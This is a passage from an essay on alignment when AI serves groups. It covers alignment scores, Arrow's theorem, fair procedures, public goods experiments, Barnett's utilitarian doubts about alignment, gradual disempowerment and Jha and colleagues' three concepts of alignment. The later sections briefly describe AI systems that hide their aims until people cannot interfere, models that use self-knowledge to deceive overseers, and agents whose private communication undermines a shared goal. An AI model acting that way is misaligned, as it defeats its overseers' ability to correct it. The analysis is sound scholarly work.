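In the third row, the residents have installed two machines that share the majority's goal. The score falls from 0.20 to 0.17, although the neighbour who wants the ramp has gained nothing and now has two more opponents. With a single dissenter the score is 2/*n*, so anyone can bring it as close to zero as they like by adding machines that agree with the majority. In the last row, the machines take the dissenter's side, and the score is again lower than 0.20, although the nine other people are now far outnumbered.

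The score measures how mixed a group is, not how well anyone in it is doing. It also treats all agents as equally likely to be drawn and ignores differences in power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest policymakers could require new models to reach certain alignment scores. If regulators used this version, a company could pass by deploying more copies of its model. It would be better to count only people and to report each person's chance of conflict separately. The dissenter's figure would then stay at 100% in the second and third rows, because she conflicts with everyone else in both.

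Kierans and colleagues can also weight conflicts by how much people care about a question, on a scale from 0 to 1. They multiply each conflict by the square root of the product of the two agents' weights. Suppose the neighbour who wants the ramp uses a wheelchair and gives the question a weight of 1, while the other nine only slightly dislike how ramps look and give it 0.04. Each conflict then counts for 0.2, and the score drops from 0.20 to 0.04. Her problem looks smaller on this measure because the people blocking the ramp barely care about it.

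The score is more useful for showing that the same agents can agree about one thing and conflict over another, which a single verdict on whether a system is aligned would hide. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shop, its customer and its recommendation system. Using weights and conflicts they chose for illustration, they score the three at 0.09 on groceries, where the system saves the customer time, and 0.42 on household goods, where it tempts her into late-night purchases she regrets.

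### Changes that make everyone better off

People who disagree can sometimes all gain from the same change. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a family's robot spends three hours a day waiting for instructions. If it planned ahead, it could help everyone more without settling any of the family's arguments.

These improvements eventually run out. Once the robot wastes no time, an extra hour for the grandmother means an hour less for somebody else. If everyone values the robot's help, every way of dividing its hours is then on the Pareto frontier, even giving them all to the father. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where making one person better off would make someone else worse off.

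*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system still has to pick one point on the frontier. It can give the family members weights, but they were arguing about how much each of them should count. It can pick arbitrarily, or it can ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. Asking is more practical than the paper suggests, since a system could, like a butler, ask about the things that matter and use its judgement about the rest.

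A rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would also protect whoever is already doing well. Abolishing slavery made slave-owners poorer, so the rule would have forbidden it.

Pareto efficiency can have harsh results when people hold different beliefs, according to a theorem by Andrew Critch that Kulveit and Hadshar discuss. If a machine serves two people efficiently by each person's own beliefs and values, it must over time give more weight to whoever predicts its observations better. Suppose a couple share a gardening robot and start with equal influence over it. Each week, she thinks rain is 90% likely and he thinks it is 50% likely. After five wet weeks, the ratio of her influence to his is 0.9⁵ to 0.5⁵, so she has about 95% of the total.

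Both would have agreed to this in advance, because each expected to be the better forecaster. But he has lost nearly all his say over the garden because he was wrong about the weather, even though what he wants from it matters as much as before. Kulveit and Hadshar call the result "somewhat cruel".

### What voting can't do

The family could vote on what the robot does. Suppose it has a free hour, and the mother, father and teenager each rank three jobs.

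| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Cook | Clean | Repair |
| Father | Clean | Repair | Cook |
| Teenager | Repair | Cook | Clean |

Two of the three family members prefer cooking to cleaning, two prefer cleaning to repairs, and two prefer repairs to cooking. Whichever job the robot does, a majority would rather it did another. If the family votes on two jobs first and then puts the winner against the third, the job left until last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

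The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this sort of trouble is unavoidable. With at least three options and at least two voters, no way of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
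- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting breaks the first condition. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, breaks the third. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) describes a project that applied the Borda count to Moral Machine, a website where people judged whom a self-driving car should save.

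The Borda count breaks the condition. Suppose all five family members choose between pasta and curry, and pasta wins by three votes to two. Somebody then adds soup. The three rank pasta first, curry second and soup third, while the other two rank curry first, soup second and pasta third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, curry gets seven points, pasta six and soup two. Curry now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about curry and pasta.

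Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to robots, and parliaments still pass tolerable laws. It shows that every rule for combining people's rankings will sometimes fail, not that every decision will be bad. The theorem also considers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If a household robot knows that the mother is exhausted and wants it to cook, while the father would merely like a tidier garage, it can break the tie by cooking. But then somebody has to decide how her exhaustion compares with his irritation, and both parents have a reason to exaggerate.

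In 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew a more cautious lesson from related theorems about what makes an outcome good for a whole population. He argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be uncertain about how to rank some outcomes, rather than maximise one fixed objective. That uncertainty would give the robot a reason to leave such decisions to the family, who would still have to make them.

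### Agreeing on a procedure instead

People who disagree about an answer can still accept a fair way of reaching it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that developers don't have to identify the true moral principles, only fair ones that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Gabriel considers one method from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what their position in society would be. For example, someone who might turn out to be a grandmother cared for by a robot would probably want it to stop her wandering into traffic, but not to lock her in her room.

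Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that aligning a system with its user's intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when it affects several parties. They also think defenders of these targets offer the wrong kind of justification, because people in a society with many moral outlooks are owed reasons for how AI systems treat them. They propose aligning AI with principles that fair processes produce. On this view, the robot could do everything the mother asked and still be misaligned because it neglected the grandmother's claims.

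One reply is that people will then dispute the procedure instead. The parents may say they should write the house rules because they know more, while the teenager wants one vote each. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the same division among proposals for AI. Some would have developers consult moral theories or people they regard as experts, and others would have the people affected decide. Steingrüber and Baum add that the second kind may be democratic in name only, depending on how they turn people's input into rules.

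In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh separates the question of which values to choose from the question of who has the authority to choose them, and by what process. She argues that anyone who wants to respect a plurality of values has to face both questions. If people needed a fair procedure to choose a procedure, they would need another fair procedure to choose that one, and so on.

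In practice, people usually stop disputing the procedure at some point. A candidate who loses an election concedes, even if she would have preferred a different voting system, because she thinks the rules are tolerable and she may win next time. Moving the dispute to the procedure can therefore be progress, since people often disagree less about how to decide than about what to decide. This works less well for a minority that expects to lose every time. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values and still place serious burdens on minorities, and it treats people's preferences as evidence about what a system should do, not as the final standard.

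Unequal power is a further difficulty. LaCroix doubts that real institutions can make a procedure completely legitimate, because some people always have more expertise, information and influence over a system's design. Like the person who sets the order of the votes, they may get their way under rules that look fair. LaCroix also points out that even a perfectly fair process would leave the other problems of delegation in place. The whole family might endorse a rule that the robot should keep the grandmother safe, and the robot might still measure her safety by how rarely she leaves the house.

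Current training methods still fall short of a fair procedure. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) considers crowdsourcing, preference training and constitutional AI. It argues that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think that a model's controversial answers are right, or makes those answers politically legitimate.

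Training may also hide the disagreement. *Justice After Identity* describes models that produce a polished compromise when people fall into opposed camps. If half the family wants the robot to report the teenager's smoking and the other half wants it to keep quiet, a robot that drops vague hints takes a middle position that nobody holds.

### Whether people's actual values are a good target

All these replies assume that a system should give people what they want, or at least what they would agree to. Kim and colleagues question whether it should copy human conduct and opinion at all, an approach they call mimetic alignment. This approach risks the naturalistic fallacy, which here means concluding what people ought to do purely from facts about what they do. For example, if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is right.

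A defender could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would cheat too. They also think the premise defeats itself, because people don't want all the values they see in others. Asking more people doesn't solve this. For example, delegates at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

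Kim and colleagues prefer to anchor a machine's conduct in values such as honesty and fairness. Such a machine would be honest, with a few exceptions such as lying to a murderer, while a machine that imitated people would be as honest as the average person. They accept that observation can help. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but this worked because those pedestrians were considerate. It might have learned to shove on a crowded New York street. Someone therefore has to choose good examples for the machine to copy, using a standard that doesn't itself come from copying.

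*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a workshop paper by Kazeev and Phan (2026), makes a similar case with more recent evidence. It argues that people's preferences in the moment often undermine what they say they want. For example, people say they want honest AI but tend to rate agreement above correction, so training on their preferences produces flattery. The paper also cites surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly.

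Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this is an opinion about what works, and many of those people may hate that it works.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences can lower. An AI system should aim at competence, by which they mean solving the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. It may not breach these limits to get better results. For example, it shouldn't give a patient an inflated prognosis, even if that might persuade her to take her medicine. Above that minimum, it can adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences, such as how much weight a family gives to independence.

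Kazeev and Phan also use the floor to argue against fair procedures, since a fair process among people who accept bribery may endorse bribery. They admit that their own tradition shaped their choice of floor, but argue that each part of the floor is judged by something other than popularity, as accuracy is judged by the facts.

The floor seems too low to achieve everything Kazeev and Phan want from it. They say it would keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. If a father in one of them asked how to make his son obey, an accurate and honest system would tell him that hitting harms children. If he replied that obedience matters more to him, helping him use hitting to get it would break neither the law nor the rule against lying. Competence doesn't rule it out either, because Kazeev and Phan let the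 user's goal decide what counts as success. To refuse, the system needs a further principle that the boy's interests count against his father's wishes, and people disagree about how far that principle goes.

A more ambitious target is what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Gabriel objected to such idealised preferences, but Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) reply in *The alignment problem's problem* that he dismissed them too quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 version, coherent extrapolated volition, is what humanity as a whole would want under those conditions. Kulveit and Hadshar think it addresses the right problem but is far from something an engineer could build.

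Idealisation would probably settle some disputes, such as those between parents who disagree about a vaccine only because one of them has the facts wrong. It would help less with the grandmother who wants to go out alone, because her family could agree on how likely she is to get lost and still disagree about how much to restrict her freedom to keep her safe.

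## The consequentialist case that alignment matters for society

For a consequentialist, alignment matters because a robot will act even if the family that owns it never agrees on what it should do, and some of its possible actions are much worse than others. The argument has four premises.

1. What matters is how good the outcomes are.
2. Outcomes depend on what agents aim at and on how much they can do.
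3. Agents with bad aims and great reach make outcomes much worse.
4. People can improve alignment at an acceptable cost.

If all this is true, a society should work on alignment, starting with the agents that have the greatest reach, whether they are government ministers or machines. But "bad aims" here means aims that lead to bad outcomes, so an agent perfectly aligned with a bad target still has bad aims. The argument therefore supports alignment only with targets that are good enough.

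### Small chances of large harms

Suppose a plumber has a 1% chance of making a mistake that would harm the 10 people in a building. The expected number of victims is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. Now suppose an AI system runs the water supply for 100 million people and has a 0.01% chance of making a mistake that would harm them all. The expected number of victims is 0.0001 × 100,000,000, or 10,000. The system is a hundred times less likely than the plumber to make a harmful mistake, but its expected harm is 100,000 times greater. Its developers would have to cut the chance of a mistake to one in a billion to bring its expected harm down to the plumber's.

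These figures are hypothetical, and real ones would be hard to obtain, because nobody can observe a 0.01% chance of a disaster that has never happened. Even if an estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, as it easily could be, the conclusion here would hold, since a tenth of 10,000 is still far more than 0.1. But the same arithmetic implies that a large enough harm outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is, and many consequentialists are reluctant to accept that conclusion.

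Great reach also multiplies benefits, so a large expected harm is a reason to improve the system but not necessarily to do without it. Limiting reach doesn't automatically reduce the expected harm either. If a thousand separate systems each served 100,000 people with the same 0.01% risk, the expected harm would still be 10,000 people. The advantage of separate systems is that engineers could check the other 999 after one failed, unless they were copies that all failed on the same day.

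Frequent use has a similar effect to wide reach. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that even a very low failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. For example, if a model has a hundred million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in a million conversations will appear about a hundred times a day.

### What public goods experiments show

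Laboratory games provide some evidence that outcomes depend on how people tend to behave, because economists can give every player the same powers. In a standard public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pool, whether or not she contributed. The table shows what happens if the other three players all make the same choice.

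| The other three | The fourth player | She earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything | Gives everything | 32 | 32 |
| Give everything | Keeps everything | 44 | 24 |
| Keep everything | Gives everything | 8 | 28 |
| Keep everything | Keeps everything | 20 | 20 |

Whatever the others do, she earns 12 more tokens by keeping hers. But if all four reason like this, each earns 20 when they could have earned 32.

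In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), groups played ten rounds in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, and ten in which they couldn't. Contributions fell to low levels without punishment. When players could punish, they punished free riders heavily, even though it brought them no material benefit, and they punished more the further someone fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose a great deal, and groups whose members stayed together came close to full cooperation.

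Without punishment, contributions can fall even if few players are thoroughly selfish. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) trace the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than them. Suppose everyone starts by giving 15 tokens to the pool and then gives four-fifths of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round, each player gives only 2 tokens.

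Punishment doesn't help everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Each player could spend a token to take three tokens away from another player. In this version, free riding stops being profitable once the other three players together spend more than four tokens on punishing the free rider.

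In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous players as much as free riders, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich were quick to cooperate, while a substantial proportion of those in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. According to the journalist's account *Human nature the world over not so fast*, average contributions ranged from 90% of players' tokens in the most cooperative group to 29% in the least. In some groups, antisocial punishment cancelled all the benefit of being able to punish.

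People everywhere faced the same payoffs and had the same powers, so the large differences in outcome came from how they used those powers. This supports the premise that outcomes depend on more than what agents can do. It also shows that punishment strengthens whatever norm people choose to enforce, including a norm against generosity.

The experiments provide much less evidence about shared values. A player who gives generously may care about the group or may only fear punishment, as with the cashier and the camera. A group can therefore get good outcomes from a shared norm even if its members value quite different things. This is encouraging for human alignment, but the players could restrain one another only because they were equally powerful.

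The comparison between countries is also limited, because most of the evidence comes from experiments with small stakes and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to cultures. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, but the punishment could be a cause or an effect of that weakness. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes the economist Herbert Gintis's attempt to link cooperation in the game with democracy, and points out that China doesn't fit, because it scores poorly on political rights but had little antisocial punishment.

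### Whose outcomes count

The argument for alignment requires only that outcomes matter a great deal, not that they are all that matters. Many people reject the stronger premise. They think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with her organs. People who hold this view can still care about outcomes such as a safe water supply.

People disagree more about whose outcomes to count. Total utilitarians want the total welfare of all beings to be as large as possible. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues that they have no obvious reason to favour human preferences over those of unaligned AIs. Suppose AI systems with their own aims replaced us and built a civilisation. If they could be better or worse off and mostly got what they wanted, their welfare would count as much as ours. Alignment would change what they want, but it might not increase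 total welfare. Barnett concludes that alignment's value to a total utilitarian is unclear and plausibly close to zero.

One reply is that unaligned systems might not be conscious, in which case their success would have no value. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not that rare. He points to octopuses, which many people believe are conscious even though their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm. He also expects aligned and unaligned systems to go through much the same pretraining, so he doubts alignment would make a system more likely to be conscious.

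This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks only aligned systems would have feelings. But a future with people in it contains some minds that are certainly conscious. A utilitarian who thinks AI systems have a 50% chance of being conscious should value an AI-only world as much as a human one only if it would contain twice as much welfare, assuming the systems are conscious. If AI systems greatly outnumbered people in either future, though, people would make little difference to the comparison.

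If unaligned systems killed everyone, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Barnett agrees that alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who gives special weight to existing people or to the survival of the human species. A total utilitarian also counts these deaths, but thinks enough happy future lives could outweigh them. Most people would find that conclusion hard to accept, which may be a better reason to doubt total utilitarianism than to doubt the value of alignment.

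**Moral uncertainty.** Suppose someone is 60% confident in total utilitarianism, on which alignment makes no difference, and 40% confident in a view on which it is very valuable. She should probably favour alignment, since she would lose nothing if the first view is right. This would change if utilitarianism implied that replacing people would be better, a possibility Barnett takes seriously. She would then have to compare what is at stake on the two views, and philosophers have no agreed way to do that.

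She could also try to keep her options open, since people who remain in control can later decide to hand the world over to AI systems, but extinction is irreversible. Barnett replies that this helps only if people would choose well, and that waiting does harm because people go on dying in the meantime. He seems right about the harm, but people have sometimes corrected serious moral mistakes, which they couldn't do here if they had died out.

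Barnett also argues that alignment with people is not the same as moral progress. He expects that aligned systems will make people much richer and that people will spend most of the money on themselves. He cites 2019 figures that put the median American household's spending on gifts and charity at about 3.1% of its budget. He also notes that most people eat meat, even though many of them dislike causing animals to suffer.

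Household budgets understate what people do for others, since they leave out most taxes and unpaid care. If incomes rose a hundredfold and people still gave the same small share, giving would also rise a hundredfold, which could do a lot of good. But the number of animals on factory farms might rise a hundredfold too. Aligned AI would probably increase both the good and the harm that people already do, and a consequentialist can't assume that the good would grow more.

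### Loyal service to a bad aim

An agent that faithfully serves a bad master does more damage than one that is lazy or disobedient. For example, a dictator can do much more harm with loyal police than with police who neglect or ignore his orders.

Suppose an AI agent's operators give it 100 orders. Ninety-nine of them would each do one unit of good, and the other would do 50 units of harm. An agent that carries out a random 60% of its orders produces 0.6 × (99 − 50), or 29.4 units of good on average. An agent that carries out 95% produces 46.6, so closer alignment with its operators makes things better. If the harmful order would do 200 units of harm instead, going from 60% to 95% lowers the average from −60.6 to −96, because better direct alignment scales up the net effect of the orders, whether good or bad.

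This assumes that an order the agent ignores does neither good nor harm. But an agent that ignores 40% of its orders may do something dangerous instead. The best agent would carry out the 99 good orders and refuse the harmful one. It would be less directly aligned than the obedient agent but closer to social alignment, and the consequentialist argument supports it.

Ball and Hackemann argue in a 2026 paper, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that techniques for aligning models also enable censorship and manipulation. For example, a developer who can train a model not to explain how to make a bomb can probably train it not to discuss a massacre.

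### What alignment costs

Alignment takes money and researchers' time, but delaying AI could do much more harm. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people it could have saved will die while developers spend extra years making it safe. Barnett therefore supports useful work on alignment but generally opposes pausing AI development for its sake. He relies partly on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which people may accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in exchange for the growth AI could bring.

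That result depends heavily on how much extra money benefits people who are already rich. In a simplified version, a year of life now is worth 6 units, and every doubling of income adds about 0.7. If AI made everyone 20 times richer, a year would be worth about 9 units, and a person who cared only about expected welfare would accept any risk of death up to 1 − 6/9, or one in three. If instead the gains shrank so quickly that no income could make a year worth more than 7 units, the same person would refuse any risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

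In Jones's models, large risks become acceptable again if AI also extends people's lives, because a year of life gained from AI is measured in the same units as a year lost to extinction. But the choice in these models is between taking the gamble and never getting the benefits. A two-year delay that halved the risk would lose only two years of benefits. If the risk started at 10%, most people would probably wait.

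Alignment can also deprive society of useful disagreement. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms everybody. If the opinion is right, people lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is wrong, they lose the better understanding they would gain by answering it.

For several decades, many Western doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of cot death. In Hong Kong, where babies usually slept on their backs, cot death was rare, and this contrast was one clue that the advice was wrong. If parents everywhere had followed the advice, nobody could have made the comparison.

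All these parents wanted a healthy baby and differed only in how they pursued that aim. The example therefore supports variety in beliefs and methods more than variety in basic aims. But societies can also be wrong about aims. If everyone in a slave-owning society in 1800 had been perfectly aligned with its prevailing norms, nobody there would have campaigned for abolition.

AI systems could entrench an error by giving everyone the same advice. They could also change the standard people judge them by, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls performative target shift. For example, people who use AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them make decisions. A system that overstepped its authority in its first year might then count as aligned in its tenth, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

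Mill's argument is weaker against limited forms of alignment. A society loses little useful variety when nobody poisons the water supply, but it would lose a great deal if everyone had the same religion, did the same sort of job and voted for the same party. Alignment is therefore most likely to do more good than harm when it aims only at a short list of prohibitions, especially if people can revise the list, and least likely to when only indoctrination would work.

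### When every part works and the whole fails

So far the argument has been about individual agents, but a society of well-aligned agents could still produce bad outcomes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* says that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligning each system doesn't guarantee that the group is aligned.

A well-known puzzle about traffic shows how this can happen. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city, and each uses a navigation app that finds her fastest route. Each of the two possible routes has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

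The city then builds a very fast shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so every app recommends the shortcut. Everyone now spends 40 minutes on each narrow road, so the trip takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching, because taking a wide road would make her trip 85 minutes. Each app serves its user by recommending the fastest route available, but every driver arrives 15 minutes later than before the shortcut was built.

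The apps fail here because they minimise each driver's own time. Apps that minimised the average time would send only 500 drivers over the shortcut and bring the average to just under 65 minutes. The example therefore shows that direct alignment doesn't compose, but it doesn't show this for social alignment. However, these socially aligned apps would give most users a reason to switch to an app that served only them, because the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5.

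Agents can also fail as a group even when they share a goal. The paper cites an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which AI agents had a common objective, but private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and lower the group's performance. Shen and colleagues built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less closely.

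*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* admits that such studies define alignment in different ways, and that none of them first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies show that safety training for each agent doesn't guarantee that a group will behave well, but they can't show that fully aligned agents would fail, which may be impossible to test until somebody builds such agents.

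Individually acceptable help can also do harm by removing a bottleneck. The paper imagines a small group of hackers that would otherwise give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system explains how the software works, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the attack possible. Similarly, anyone could send a public agency hundreds of comments before AI, but few people had the time. AI makes it easy to overwhelm an agency that expects comments to come from people.

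One response is to align groups of agents as well as individuals. The paper argues that the same problem returns when those groups deal with people and institutions, so people have to establish alignment again at each level. That seems right, but it is also true of human societies. Honest citizens don't automatically make a well-run country, which is why cities charge tolls and agencies limit submissions. The need for institutions doesn't make individual honesty any less useful.

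### How institutions could stop needing people

Institutions may serve people partly because they need them, and AI would remove that need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. They call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they think economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned at present. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

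Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Firms make coffee because people want coffee, and people can pay for it because firms need their work. If AI did the work, people would lose most of their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors. Students might also stop learning skills for work they expected AI to take over, which would make the switch to AI even more attractive.

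States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work, and a third of workers go on strike. It loses about 27% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies replaced most of this revenue, and taxes on work brought in only 5%, the same strike would cost the government less than 2%. Countries that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial comparison, since some of them can ignore their citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from.

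Culture also depends on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

People could become richer while their share of economic decisions shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems could put these resources to more profitable use. Either could happen even if every firm had AI that did exactly what the firm wanted, so aligning each system with its operator wouldn't prevent them.

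Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice and try to resist, a loss of influence in one area weakens their resistance in the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use some of the profit to lobby and to change public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too one-sided. He says that in such scenarios feedback only makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they believe about AI before it has had most of its effects. Just as a bank can collapse because its customers wrongly believe it is about to, an expected loss of jobs could lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict while people are still employed. He calls such a sudden break a social singularity.

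Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of his argument and reply that people need to act while they still have leverage, since strikes work only as long as employers need workers.

### Aligning institutions together with AI

If institutions can turn well-aligned systems to bad ends, one remedy is to align the institutions and the systems together. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose this and explain how an aim can get lost in a chain of institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommendation system can only measure engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level responds to the one below, but none of them measures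 whether the user has found that connection.

Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way institutions represent what people value. A list of preferences records that someone chose to scroll for three hours, but not whether she was enjoying her friends' news or couldn't stop. In plain text, such as the written principles developers give a model, someone can mention friendship without explaining what makes it valuable or how it relates to anything else. Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which include reasons and social context and distinguish lasting values from cravings and fashions. If a user mentioned her health, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wanted energy to play with her children, not the longest possible life.

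These models are meant not to favour any particular idea of a good life. That may be difficult, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as a craving. A monk and a professional gamer, for example, might classify ten hours of gaming differently.

Better information also won't change an institution that has no reason to use it. A company could know exactly what its users value and still earn more by keeping them scrolling. Edelman and colleagues recognise this and also propose new market mechanisms and faster democratic regulation, which are probably the more important part of the plan. But they describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

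### What automation can do to cooperation

Even good institutions need people who know how to cooperate, and automation could take away some of the places where they learn. At work, people have to get along with colleagues they didn't choose, who may be of a different age, class or religion. They practise settling disagreements and make acquaintances who are useful later. If a firm replaced half of a team with AI that does exactly what the firm wants, output could rise while the remaining employees dealt with one another far less.

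Financial trading may already have changed in this way. Before electronic trading, traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stood in a pit and shouted their orders. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that reciprocity and reputation mattered a lot there. Now orders can come from anywhere, and traders usually don't know who or what is on the other side. Often it is an algorithm. Each algorithm may serve its owner well, but the owners have less reason to treat one another decently.

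The change also had benefits, because the pit favoured tall people with loud voices and an electronic market is open to almost anyone. Automation came alongside many other changes in finance, so we can't be sure how much of the loss of cooperation it caused. It is still a conjecture that AI will have the same effect in ordinary workplaces.

Public goods experiments suggest one way AI could weaken a team's enforcement of its norms. To punish free riders, players need to know who contributed what and have a way to respond. In a workplace, colleagues soon complain to someone who never does her share of the dull work. If AI does that work, nobody needs to complain, and the team may lose the habit of enforcing its norms. That would matter little on most days, but it could matter a lot if the team faced a problem the AI couldn't solve.

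## The objection that alignment is too vague to study

The case for working on alignment depends on people being able to tell when they have improved it. Critics who find the word "alignment" too vague doubt that people can, but they may have any of four different complaints.

Suppose a pharmacy chain announces that its customer assistant is 94% aligned.

- One customer asks what "aligned" means here. The assistant might do what customers ask, do what the company wants or avoid harming the public, and a system can do one of these without the others. The word is ambiguous.
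- Another agrees that the assistant shouldn't push products, but can't say where a suggestion becomes pressure. Mentioning a vitamin once is fine and mentioning it ten times isn't, but no exact number separates the two. The word has blurred boundaries, which is what philosophers usually mean by "vague".
- Two customers read the same conversations and disagree about whether the assistant should sell a homeopathic remedy to a man who asks for one. They dispute what should count as aligned.
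- A pharmacist asks where the 94% came from. The company wrote the test questions itself, and nobody has checked whether the score predicts what the assistant tells a frightened parent at 2 a.m. The complaint is that nobody has measured alignment, or perhaps that nobody can.

The company could resolve the ambiguity by saying that "aligned" means obeying the company's written rules. It could reduce the blur by adding a rule that the assistant may mention a product only once. Some customers would still think the rule is bad, so the company would have to give reasons for it. It would also need evidence of how often the assistant breaks the rule.

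### Three concepts and six problems

Jha and colleagues develop the complaint about ambiguity by distinguishing three concepts of AI alignment.

- **Task reliability.** A system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Researchers compare behaviour they can easily measure, such as how accurately a model describes a picture, with what its developers intended.
- **Social judiciousness.** A system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
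- **Takeover avoidance.** A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The main worry is a future system that hides its aims until people can no longer interfere.

The first two resemble direct and social alignment. Even task reliability is ambiguous, because "what people want" could mean any of the targets on Gabriel's list.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one concept can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. A model that hallucinates less spreads less misinformation, which is good for social judiciousness. But it may also understand its own situation better, and a system with bad aims could use that understanding to deceive the people overseeing it. Someone worried about takeover might therefore oppose the improvement unless it came with specific safeguards. The table lists this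 case and three others they discuss.

| Change | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model makes up fewer facts | Better | Better | Possibly worse |
| A feed gets more clicks, as its developers intended | Better | Worse if users become addicted or polarised | Little direct effect |
| Developers train a model's written reasoning to look harmless | Looks better | Little direct effect | Worse if the model learns to hide its intentions |
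| Developers filter harmful material out of the training data | Little cost | Better | Better |

The hallucination example is an argument about what could happen. Jha and colleagues leave open whether reducing hallucination measurably increases the abilities a scheming system would need.

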